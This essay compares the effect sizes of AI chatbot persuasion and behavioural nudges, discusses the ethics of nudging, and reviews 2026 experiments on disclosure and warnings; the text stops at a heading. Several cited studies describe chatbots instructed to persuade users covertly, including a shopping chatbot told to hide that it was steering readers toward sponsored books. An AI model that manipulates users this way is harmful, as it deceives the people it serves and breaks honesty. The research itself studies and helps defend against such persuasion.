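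The team then tested whether the chatbot versions that changed the most minds also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. By a standard approximation, the first is compatible with a true correlation from −0.47 to 0.55, and the second with one from −0.60 to 0.79.

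The results for individual strategies are better evidence. Models told to provide information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes, but they had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the techniques had the largest, at 23.7. The strategies varied much less in their effect on signing than in their effect on support for the petition, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with a strategy's effect on attitudes (0.85) but not clearly with its effect on signing (−0.16).

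One explanation is that the conversations affected different people in different ways. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. Many nudges also work on people who already agree. A flu vaccination reminder, for example, mainly helps people who are willing to be vaccinated but haven't got round to it. One of the chatbot's most effective strategies was asking people to plan when and how to act, which nudge units also do in their letters. This raised signing by 21.2 percentage points in the chatbot experiment, whereas the nudge units' interventions had an average effect of 1.4 points.

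We can't infer from this fifteenfold difference how much better a chatbot is than a letter. The participants were paid for their attention, the petition was one click away, and the question came immediately after the conversation. Signing is also easy compared with most of what nudge units try to encourage. But the study does show that we can't simply scale down the AI effects by assuming that people change their opinions more readily than their behaviour. It also means that ranking chatbots by their effect on attitudes may be a poor way to predict which would get people to act.

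### Volunteers, minutes and missed letters

Most people in the nudge units' trials were using a public service, whereas AI trials mostly recruit people who have signed up to take surveys for money. All 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues used participants from Prolific, MTurk or Lucid, which are online marketplaces for such work.

Some evidence suggests that the measured effect depends on who is sampled. The overt conversation about basic income moved registered voters by 0.36 standard deviations, while similar conversations moved Prolific users by 0.56 or 0.82, depending on the model. The voters had already been using the researchers' chatbot for about three months, which may also have contributed to the gap. But if part of the gap exists because Prolific users are easier to persuade, the larger effects in the literature would shrink in a sample closer to the public.

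The treatments also differ in length. A text message about a vaccination takes a few seconds to read, while a typical conversation in these experiments takes about ten minutes. More time presumably means more persuasion, but time can't explain everything. In the British experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a 200-word message, which takes about a minute to read, had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Dividing each effect by the number of minutes therefore wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the short message would look several times as powerful as the conversation even though it persuaded people less.

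The comparison favours the AI conversation because its effect was measured sooner. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla asked about basic income immediately after the overt conversation, while the pharmacy trial counted flu vaccinations over three months. If the conversation's effect faded at the rate that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in their follow-up, 14 percent of it would remain after most of a year. It would fall from 0.36 to 0.05, which is about the corrected average for nudges. The effect of a nudge towards a single action doesn't fade in this way, since someone who got a flu vaccination because of a text is still vaccinated after forgetting the text.

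Finally, the experiments differ in whom they count. The nudge units' average, also a *d* of about 0.04, includes everyone who was sent a letter or email, whether or not they opened it. If only a quarter of them read it and it had no effect on the rest, the effect on readers would be about 0.16. The 0.36 for the overt conversation comes from people who were already taking a survey when the conversation began, so almost nobody missed it.

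We can also convert the conversation to the nudge units' basis. Of the 8,253 people who saw Chen, Kalla and colleagues' offer of a dollar for talking to a political chatbot, 73 took it up. If a conversation moves those who have it by 0.36, and the advertisement has no effect on anyone else, the average effect on everyone who saw the invitation is

$$\frac{73}{8253} \times 0.36 \approx 0.003$$

This is less than a tenth of the corrected nudge average. The calculation is crude because those 73 people may be unusually easy or hard to persuade, but it reverses the ranking for a campaign choosing between a mass mailing and a chatbot.

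### Could publication bias inflate the AI results too?

AI persuasion is a fashionable subject, and a paper reporting that chatbots changed people's minds is probably easier to publish than one reporting that they didn't. The question is how much difference this could make. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and journals publish only significant positive results. The average published effect is then

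$$E[d \mid \text{published}] = s\,\frac{\varphi(1.96)}{1-\Phi(1.96)} \approx 2.34\,s$$

where *s* is the standard error and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. For a trial with 100 people in each group, *s* is about 0.14, so a literature of such trials would report an average effect of 0.33 for something useless. For the trial of bedtime texts, whose result came from 20 teenagers, *s* is about 0.49 and the formula gives 1.15. The reported effect was 1.18. For the overt conversation about basic income, *s* is 0.027, so the same selection could produce an effect of only 0.06. Publication bias can still hide failed AI studies, but it can't easily turn an effect of zero into 0.36 in samples this large.

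Hölbling and colleagues tested for publication bias in two ways. Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report larger effects, was significant (*p* = 0.018). The trim-and-fill method added no missing studies, and they concluded that the risk was low. With only 12 effects, neither test is very informative. They also left out four studies because they couldn't get the necessary statistics from the researchers. A journal might be equally interested in results favoring the models and results favoring the human persuaders, so we can infer little from these tests about publication bias among studies that compare a chatbot with no persuasion at all.

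Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, makes it harder, though not impossible, to pick whichever analysis looks best. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) examined 32 trials for which the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences had published both a plan and a report. In 30 of them, the report gave the main outcome as planned or disclosed the change. But 28 of the plans didn't specify a sample size, which would allow researchers to stop collecting data once the result looked good. Twenty-two plans included additional checks on the result, but 14 of the corresponding reports left those checks out.

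The same paper reanalysed the trials that DellaVigna and Linos had collected from this office and another nudge unit. A complete record of trials prevents anyone from hiding a whole study, but researchers can still choose which of a study's outcomes to emphasise. Models that assumed such selective reporting fitted the data better than models that didn't, and received about three quarters of the weight when the analysis allowed for three groups of nudges. The missing results seemed to be mainly ones in which a nudge backfired. Maier and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, but it means that even the estimate of 1.4 percentage points may be a little too high.

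Researchers who study AI persuasion have some of the same freedom. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, for example, disclose that they chose the analysis behind the 21-point ballot effect after the experiment, although their main comparison followed the plan. Researchers can also choose a favourable topic for a preregistered study, as these three did with basic income, and no statistical correction can show what would have happened with abortion. This is less of a concern for the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which covered 707 issues.

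### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Most of these problems disappear when researchers test both kinds of influence on similar people and measure the same outcome. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign-style videos of 30 to 60 seconds. In August 2025, the researchers recruited 12,988 people on Prolific and assigned each to one of two issues, the federal minimum wage or lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote about 600 words and the participant wrote 68.

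On tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5, so the chatbots were about one and a half times as effective. All four models had a larger effect than the video, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

On the minimum wage, the chatbots argued against an increase and moved people by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the video. This comparison is less reliable than the first because the video failed to load. The researchers instead used an estimate from their earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. The reweighting cut the estimate by nearly 40 percent, from 9.7 points to 5.9, which is surprising because Chen and colleagues describe the measured differences between the two groups of participants as small. Without the reweighting, the chatbots' effect is about 1.4 times the video's, similar to the result on tuition.

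A second experiment, in November 2025, had no video but tested newer models, which argued against what each participant already believed. Their average effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An advertisement is not strictly a nudge, since it tries to persuade, but the comparison helps explain the table. In this setting, a video of less than a minute moved support for a policy by 13.5 points, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla liken the tiny effect of their stealth persuasion to that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view candidates. Any persuader probably benefits when people are paid for their attention, the policy is unfamiliar and the question comes immediately afterwards. Much of the nine-to-one ratio between the overt conversation and the corrected nudge therefore has nothing to do with AI.

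### Steering the choice of a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closest to testing a nudge against AI persuasion. In this shopping experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

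Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. Others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot had four versions. One showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and the other three had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Of those three, one came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another had instructions to hide what it was doing.

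| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

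Moving books up the search page is choice architecture, and it had little or no effect. The result was 2.4 points above chance, which is not statistically significant and converts to a *d* of about 0.06, close to the corrected nudge average. Persuasion by the chatbot raised the result 38.8 points above the search page's, or about 0.9 standard deviations. The chat format did not make the difference, because the chatbot that only put sponsored books first did not do significantly better than the search page.

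Participants had little at stake, however. After choosing, they could swap the book for a dollar, and more than 60 percent in every condition did so. Salvi and colleagues point out that people who had been persuaded kept their book about as often as the others, and infer that the chatbot had really convinced them. But most participants evidently valued their book at less than a dollar, and people who care little which book they get should be easy to steer. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions and about one point in the search condition.

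The concealed version and the eight weeks of stealth persuasion both hid the model's purpose, but concealed persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 18.3 points over search placement, while stealth persuasion changed the ballot result by about one point. The shoppers had come for advice on the very choice the model was meant to influence, and they chose right away. The basic income chatbot could argue its case only when the subject came up. The low stakes of choosing a book probably also made persuasion easier.

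Search placement is a mild nudge, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap. For example, the researchers could have put a sponsored book in everyone's basket by default and let people replace it. Szaszi and colleagues see no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges in general, but they make an exception for defaults.

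## Which arguments for nudging depend on weak influence?

The main arguments for nudging don't require the average effect to be small. Thaler and Sunstein argue that someone has to arrange people's options anyway, that people stay free to choose otherwise, that good steering makes them better off by their own judgement, and that it puts little burden on people who already choose well. The claims about freedom and burden require that a person can easily go against the nudge, but an influence can be easy to resist and still change what a great many people choose. Defaults, which can be the strongest nudges, are a good test of whether the arguments hold when the effects are large.

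### Someone has to arrange the options

A cafeteria has to put its food in some order. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first. She could put the food that is best for them first, order the food at random, try to make everyone obese, or give customers what they would choose on their own. The last, seemingly neutral option may not exist, because if customers' choices depend on the order, the director can't use those choices to set it.

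This argument doesn't depend on the effect being weak. It would fail if the order had no effect, because the director would then have nothing to decide. The larger the effect, the harder it is for her to find a neutral arrangement.

An employer might try to avoid the problem by making every employee tick yes or no. Thaler and Sunstein reply that requiring a choice also has effects. It leads to higher pension enrolment than an opt-in rule and lower than an opt-out rule, and it forces a decision on people who would rather not make one.

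The argument shows only that the director must pick some order. She doesn't have to move the desserts to a separate counter, and Thaler and Sunstein defend that step on a different ground, that some diners would welcome help with temptation. Similarly, a chatbot asked to compare pension funds has to list them in some order, but it doesn't have to bring up basic income.

Hausman and Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, reject the idea that unavoidable influence excuses deliberate influence. They argue that calculated shaping of choices "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if people would have chosen just as badly without it (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, considers it pointless to object to nudging as such, since nature and the weather nudge us too. This reply doesn't answer Hausman and Welch's objection,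 because the weather has no will to impose. It works better for a cafeteria director who can't forget that the order of the food affects what people choose, since any order she now picks is in some sense deliberate. It doesn't justify influence by someone who could have left the other person alone.

### Free to choose otherwise

Sunstein answers critics who fear for human agency by saying that nudges preserve agency because they preserve freedom of choice. If freedom of choice means only that every option is still available, nudges can preserve it even when they have large effects and are hard to resist. For example, a hypnotist could give someone an overwhelming craving for cake while leaving fruit available.

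By definition, people must also be able to avoid a nudge easily and cheaply. Sunstein and Thaler write that the most cautious versions of their approach impose only "trivial costs" on people who want something else. But people may not take an option even when doing so is easy. When American tax law changed so that employees could pay for workplace parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago switched its staff to the cheaper arrangement unless they objected. Parking there cost up to $1,200 a year. Sunstein and Thaler suspect that if the university had required a form to switch, many professors, probably including themselves, would have lost it in their offices and kept overpaying, even though returning it would have been easy.

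In their argument, freedom to opt out also protects people from planners who are mistaken or have bad motives. This protection only works if enough people notice a bad plan and leave it. The strength of an influence does matter here, because if an arrangement keeps nearly everyone in place whether it is good or bad, the right to leave does little to correct the planner's mistakes.

### Better off by their own judgement

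Sunstein and Thaler argue that people could use some help, citing a study in which employees saw the projected retirement income from three unlabelled investment portfolios. One was their own, and the others matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

The welfare argument for nudging does not depend on weak influence. Sunstein argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that concern for welfare makes much nudging obligatory, not just permissible. This argument works only if nudges have effects large enough to be worthwhile, and a stronger nudge is better than a weaker one if the planner has correctly identified what people would want on reflection. A stronger nudge also does more harm if the planner is wrong, which is a reason to choose the aim carefully.

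The harder requirement is that people's judgement should exist independently of the influence. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2018), a reply to the economist Robert Sugden, Sunstein distinguishes three groups: people who have clear preferences beforehand, people with a self-control problem, and people who would be content with more than one outcome or whose preferences the nudge itself creates. For the third group, he accepts that the "as judged by themselves" test leaves the choice architect with several options.

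In *Should 'nudge' be salvaged?*, the bioethicist Alan Wertheimer describes a man with diabetes who ignores all advice to exercise until someone tells him that diabetes may cause impotence. Then he wants to exercise. He will probably be glad of the advice afterwards, but he would be just as glad if it were false and he never found out. Thaler and Sunstein can exclude the false version because they ask what people would choose with complete information. What their test implies is less clear when someone changes their mind about immigration or basic income, because well-informed people can disagree about those. Approval afterwards proves little if persuading someone also changes the standard by which we judge the result.

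### Little cost to people who already choose well

Colin Camerer, Samuel Issacharoff and colleagues defend "asymmetric" paternalism, which helps people who make mistakes and does very little harm to fully rational people. Sunstein and Thaler describe this work as closely related to their own. They say their approach may or may not be asymmetric in this sense, but much of its appeal is that it does little harm to people who don't make mistakes.

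We can write the balance of gains and losses as

$$W = n_e\,m_e\,b \;-\; n_w\,\big[\,m_w\,h + (1-m_w)\,c\,\big]$$

Here *nₑ* people would choose badly if left alone, and the influence moves a share *mₑ* of them, who gain *b* each. Another *n_w* people would choose well. The influence moves a share *m_w* of them, who lose *h* each, and the rest lose *c* each by avoiding it. The asymmetry argument requires only that the part in square brackets stay small. The formula does not limit how many of the *nₑ* people the influence may move.

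Suppose 100 employees have not joined their employer's pension plan. Seventy of them would benefit from it but never get round to joining, and 30 are right to stay out because they have debts to pay. The employer enrols everyone automatically. Of the 70, 60 stay in and gain $500 a year each. Of the 30, 25 opt out, which costs each of them $10 worth of time, and five forget and lose $300 each. The policy puts 65 of the 100 employees in the plan, which is a very large effect, yet the people with debts lose only $1,750 in total, while the 60 who benefit gain $30,000.

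Suppose instead that the employer keeps the opt-in rule and has a chatbot argue for the plan. The chatbot also moves 65 people into the plan, but they are 40 of the 70 who would benefit and 25 of the 30 with debts. If the other five with debts each spend $10 worth of time turning it down, the total loss to people with debts is $7,550, more than four times as much as before, and the gains fall to $20,000. The average effect is the same and saying no is just as easy, but that only protects people who still want to say no, and the chatbot has persuaded most of the people with debts to join.

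### What "mild" can mean

Sunstein and Thaler call their paternalism weak because it blocks no choices, but readers can easily take this as a claim about how much it changes people's behaviour. Calling an influence "mild" can mean that its average effect in a population is small, that a particular person would find it easy to resist, or that it leaves the person's reasoning alone. An influence can be mild in one of these senses without being mild in the others.

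Suppose that 100 people visit an online shop with a countdown timer that says the sale ends in ten minutes. Ninety-eight ignore it, but the other two are compulsive shoppers who can't stop themselves from buying things they can't afford. The average effect is two percentage points. Now suppose that a canteen sign recommends the soup, and 20 out of 100 customers have it instead of the sandwich they would otherwise have picked. Any of them could easily have had the sandwich, and would have if they had cared. The average effect is 20 points. A meta-analysis would record the sign's effect as ten times as large as the timer's, even though only the timer influenced people in a way they couldn't resist.

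Whether an influence bypasses reasoning is a separate question from how many people it affects or how easy it is to resist. The sign might mention that the cook made the soup that morning, which is a reason to choose it. The canteen might instead put the soup at the front of the queue and say nothing. Both could lead the same 20 people to choose the soup, and both would be easy to ignore. Reasons can also be impossible to resist. Someone who has followed a proof that there are infinitely many primes can't simply decide to doubt the conclusion.

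A trial of the timer and the sign would measure effects of two and 20 percentage points, but it wouldn't show who could have resisted. If the timer put nobody off buying, it overpowered at most two people in 100, whereas the sign could have overpowered anywhere from zero to 20. A small average effect is therefore somewhat reassuring when nobody knows how resistible an influence is, but in a country with 50 million adults, two in 100 is still a million people. A better test would give people a reason to refuse. If a 50 pence discount on the sandwich wiped out the soup's lead, the customers could evidently have resisted the sign.

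Wertheimer asks whether people could find an influence easy to resist and yet virtually always go along with it. It seems they could. Almost everyone accepts a free upgrade on a train, though anyone could turn it down. De Marco and Douglas (2023) note in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that several philosophers nevertheless treat a nudge's effectiveness as a sign that it is hard to resist. De Marco and Douglas doubt that the connection is so direct, and the soup and timer examples suggest they are right.

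### Making use of people's flaws

Hausman and Welch object mainly to how nudges work. In a passage quoted by Siipi, they write that nudges are needed because of flaws in people's decision-making and "work by making use of those flaws". On this view, a nudge that relies on inattention is objectionable even if it sways only two people in 100, while a sound argument that sways 80 may be fine. Hausman and Welch admit that rational persuaders may succeed because of "the softness of our smile or our aura of authority", but they still see a large difference in aim and attitude between offering facts and valid arguments and taking advantage of someone's inattention. By this standard, the large effects of AI persuasion don't count against it, though its methods might.

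Sunstein replies that many nudges don't exploit a flaw. A reminder responds to inattention without exploiting it, and satellite navigation would be useful even to someone with no biases. This is a good answer for reminders and information, but a weaker one for defaults, because Sunstein himself lists inertia and procrastination among the reasons nudges work.

A survey that Sunstein discusses in his reply to critics suggests that part of the public shares Hausman and Welch's concern. Hagman and colleagues described eight nudges to 952 people in Sweden and the United States. More than 80 percent of people in each country accepted a letter reminding taxpayers that paying is the right thing to do. Six of the nudges won a majority in both countries. The other two, both defaults, won a majority only in Sweden, where more than 60 percent accepted each. Among Americans, 42.9 percent accepted automatic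 registration as an organ donor, and 45.7 percent accepted a climate fee that airlines would add to the fare unless the traveller declined it.

Sunstein suspects that people object when choice architects use inertia against them in a decision that is morally sensitive or costs money. He adds that this needs more testing. People may instead have disliked the state presuming consent to take their organs. Still, opting out is as easy in these cases as in defaults that most people accept, so that ease isn't enough to make a default acceptable to everyone.

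### Resisting an influence without noticing it

The philosopher Yashar Saghai has the most developed account of when a nudge is easy to resist. On his view, someone can easily resist an influence if they can notice the pressure and inhibit the impulse it triggers, and if nothing in the situation makes either difficult. A diner who notices that the cakes are at eye level and can ignore the temptation meets these conditions, but someone who is exhausted, frightened or deceived may not.

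The role of deception in this account is disputed. In one experiment, researchers falsely told participants that they had loved asparagus as children, and the participants became keener to eat it. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks people in this position can easily recognise that someone is putting pressure on them. Saghai (2013) disagrees in *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, because the experiment was designed to stop participants from noticing the pressure. The participants believed they were filling in questionnaires about food and personality.

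One argument for requiring nudges to be transparent is that a nudge is permissible only if people can easily resist it, that they can resist it only if they can easily become aware of it, and that they can become aware of it only if it is transparent. De Marco and Douglas reject the second premise, that people can resist a nudge only if they can easily become aware of it.

De Marco and Douglas give a counterexample set in an office cafeteria. Giovanni, the head of a company, wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has them placed at eye level and tells nobody why. One employee, Jacob, has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, so he looks for something healthier and takes it. Jacob can see where the snacks are, but he doesn't know that their position affects what people choose or that someone put them there for that purpose. De Marco and Douglas say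 that he easily resisted the nudge.

De Marco and Douglas add the case of Liliana to answer a possible objection, that Jacob felt no pull from the snacks and so had nothing to resist. Like Jacob, Liliana doesn't know about the nudge, but she is on a diet and does feel tempted. She reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves the snack. In another version, she pictures the chocolate pudding as mud, and the temptation fades.

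A critic could object that resisting a nudge requires intending to defy the nudger, which neither of them does. De Marco and Douglas answer that resistance in this sense can't matter much morally. Suppose a cafeteria quietly puts salad at eye level, and a customer who wants cake easily takes cake. In the critic's sense, she can't resist the salad's placement, because she doesn't know about it. If that mattered much morally, there would be a strong objection to the placement, which is hard to believe.

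Apart from I-resistance, Saghai's later account is closer to theirs than it first appears. In his reply to critics, he redefines awareness of the pressure as recognising that what one is about to do conflicts with one's goals. He says this can happen unconsciously, as when a cyclist riding on autopilot suddenly notices a problem on the road. By this standard, Jacob only has to detect that a snack conflicts with his diet. He can do this out of habit, without knowing about Giovanni's plan.

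De Marco and Douglas add that openness can even make a nudge harder to resist. If an employer tells staff that it enrols them in a pension plan by default because it wants them to save more, they may take this as advice from someone who knows better.

Their argument is convincing for snack placement, but it depends on Jacob having a firm goal that the placement doesn't change. If Giovanni had instead persuaded him, falsely, that the snacks build muscle, Jacob's desire for an athletic body would lead him to eat them, and his discipline would make things worse. Saghai describes a related problem with misleading political statistics. A voter may sense that something is wrong and hold back from believing them, but without enough statistical knowledge she can't work out what to believe instead. Habits and goals can protect people against temptation, but they help much less against a bad argument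 about how to achieve those goals.

### Defaults as a test case

In Madrian and Shea's pension study, initial enrolment was 49 percent without default enrolment and 86 percent with it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the default changed the outcome for about 37 employees in every 100. Another 14 stayed out despite the default, which shows that leaving was possible, but not whether the 37 had considered leaving and decided against it.

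Thaler and Sunstein take low opt-out rates as a sign that employees are satisfied, and they suggest that a planner who is unsure what people want could choose the rule with the fewest opt-outs. A footnote in Sunstein and Thaler's longer article casts doubt on this suggestion. In Madrian and Shea's study, a majority of automatically enrolled employees kept the default contribution rate of 3 percent of pay, which fewer than 1 percent of earlier employees had chosen. A substantial majority also left all their savings in the default money market fund, a choice that fewer than 1 percent had made before. Most employees may have wanted to join the plan, but it is hard to believe that most also wanted that rate and that fund.

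Car insurance in two American states is a similar case. New Jersey's default policy was cheaper and limited the right to sue, and about 20 percent of drivers paid more for the full right. Pennsylvania's default policy cost more and included the full right, and 75 percent kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states wanted different things. If they wanted the same things, the default decided the outcome for about 55 drivers in every 100. With an effect that large, it would be hard to argue that each default served drivers by their own judgement, unless most would have been content with either policy.

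Defaults also have a large average effect. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average *d* of 0.68, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation about basic income. The average may be too high for the same reasons as other averages of published nudges, and some of the studies found no effect or a negative one. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A recommendation may engage people's reasoning to some extent, since an employer's choice of plan is some evidence about which plan is good. A default can therefore be strong, easy to opt out of and only partly dependent on inertia.

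How strong a default seems depends on what it is compared with, as organ donation shows. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate, compared with 82 percent when they had to opt out and 79 percent when they had to choose without a default. The opt-out rule therefore raised agreement by 40 points compared with the opt-in rule, but by only three compared with having no default. The opt-in rule, which many people think of as leaving everyone alone, lowered agreement by 37 points compared with having no default. These choices were hypothetical, and registering is only the first step towards a donation, since doctors in many countries still consult the family.

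A default can also change people's choices much more than it changes the outcome that justified it. For *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi and colleagues followed savings in nine American company pension plans. They estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income, and that automatically increasing contributions over time adds another 0.3 percent. Many employees withdraw their savings when they change jobs, and many decline the automatic increases. Only about 40 percent of employees whose default was to have increases had one on the first scheduled date.

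These results give more support to the claim that people can depart from defaults than to the claim that defaults make them much better off. People who decline an increase are clearly resisting the default, but those who withdraw money after losing a job may just need it. Either way, the policy looks much more powerful when judged by the jump in enrolment than by its effect on people's savings.

### Did the defenders rely on small effects?

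When Sunstein and Thaler introduced their position in 2003, they emphasised how large the effects could be, citing "dramatic increases in enrollment" and the "surprisingly powerful influences" of design on people's choices. Their favourite success was Save More Tomorrow, a programme in which employees agree in advance to save more each time they get a raise. In the first company to use it, the employees who joined went from saving 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years, though that comparison has no control group and these employees had volunteered to save more. An influence that people sign up for and can leave at any time fits Sunstein and Thaler's defence well, however much it changes what people do.

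But they did assume other kinds of limits. In a footnote, Sunstein and Thaler say it would be "fanatical" to let autonomy override every other consideration "in the settings that we discuss", which are mostly matters such as savings, insurance and lunch. Saghai similarly thinks that even a controlling influence can be acceptable when the choice is unimportant, but that interfering with choices that shape a person's life needs a much stronger justification. These arguments don't automatically justify influencing someone's politics.

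Sunstein and Thaler also assumed that nudges only shift choices within a certain range. Employees may have no settled view on whether to save 3 percent of their income or 6 percent, but no way of framing the choice would lead most of them to save 99 percent. Siipi concludes more generally that an easily avoided nudge can only work on people who have no strong preference or who don't think the choice over. A nudge could therefore have a huge average effect without changing what people with firm convictions choose.

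Conversations with language models don't seem to have the same limit. In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, people who disagreed with the model at the start moved by about 15 points. A shift of that size may leave someone on the same side of an issue. But these people, like the customer who came in for a salami pizza, started with a preference, and the conversation made many of them less sure of it.

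## Can people resist a persuasive model if they are told its purpose?

People who know what a persuasive chatbot is trying to do can partly resist it. In experiments from 2026, telling people the chatbot's purpose, or warning them that chatbots can have such a purpose, cut its effect on attitudes by about half. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI made almost no difference. This matters for the ethics of nudging because Thaler and Sunstein rely on openness to keep nudgers honest.

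### Defending a policy and disclosing each use

Thaler and Sunstein's condition, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls, is that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. They argue that officials who would be embarrassed to explain a policy probably have a bad one, and that a government that hides its methods treats citizens as tools instead of respecting them. They also recommend the condition to private companies.

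A city council can meet this condition without telling diners about every nudge. It can announce that its canteens put salad first and explain why, without putting a sign on the counters. *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) describes two stricter requirements that a House of Lords committee considered in 2011. The first was to tell people directly about each nudge, and the second was to ensure that a perceptive person could spot it. The committee thought the first was ethically better but accepted the second, partly because full disclosure might make nudges less effective. Luc Bovens had raised the same worry, writing that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

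With a chatbot, a public defence of the policy leaves users less well informed. A company could announce on its website that its assistant promotes basic income, and defend the choice well, but someone asking for help with a job application might never have read the announcement. Even a perceptive user would find the influence hard to spot, because they see only their own conversations.

### An AI label and a statement of purpose

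Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies using facts and evidence. Its instructions told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
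- The second group first saw a card saying that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat.
- The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. It said, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and revealed that they told it to hide its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. The estimated difference between the label and disclosure groups was 6.8 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 9.3, so the disclosure reduced the shift by roughly 30 to 70 percent.

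The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In the control group, 98 percent said so afterwards, and 29.5 percent falsely remembered seeing a label.

Labels also do little to make written messages less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about a policy and said it came from an expert AI model, said it came from a human policy expert, or named no source. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

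The evidence is less uniform when researchers present a chatbot as a human. Doing so made no significant difference in the conspiracy experiment that PsyPost reported, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot arguing against COVID-19 conspiracy theories reduced belief by about 13 points when participants thought it was human and by seven when they knew it was an AI. The measured gap may be somewhat larger than the true one, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human and who may also have been harder to persuade. An earlier survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), cites an experiment in which people were more willing to act on a model's legal advice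 than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source.

People may be more easily persuaded when they mistake a chatbot for a human, at least on health or legal questions. A label saying that it is a chatbot can prevent that mistake, but does little for people who already know.

### A general warning

The intent disclosure told people exactly what the chatbot would argue. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a much vaguer warning also works. The warning said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, models argued against people's views on housing and other political topics. The warnings reduced the change in attitudes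 by 48 percent (interval 37 to 59).

In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the model would take. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can usually tell which side a chatbot is on once it starts arguing, so they may only need a reminder that it might have one.

The 48 percent figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and then averaged those percentages. In points, the average reduction was 2.1 and the average change in the control groups was 8.4, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two averages probably weight the experiments differently. Some of the 8.4 points may also come from the usual drift of strong ratings towards the middle, in which case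 the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a different warning had a smaller effect. GPT-4.1 tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28 percent.

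### How knowing the purpose might help

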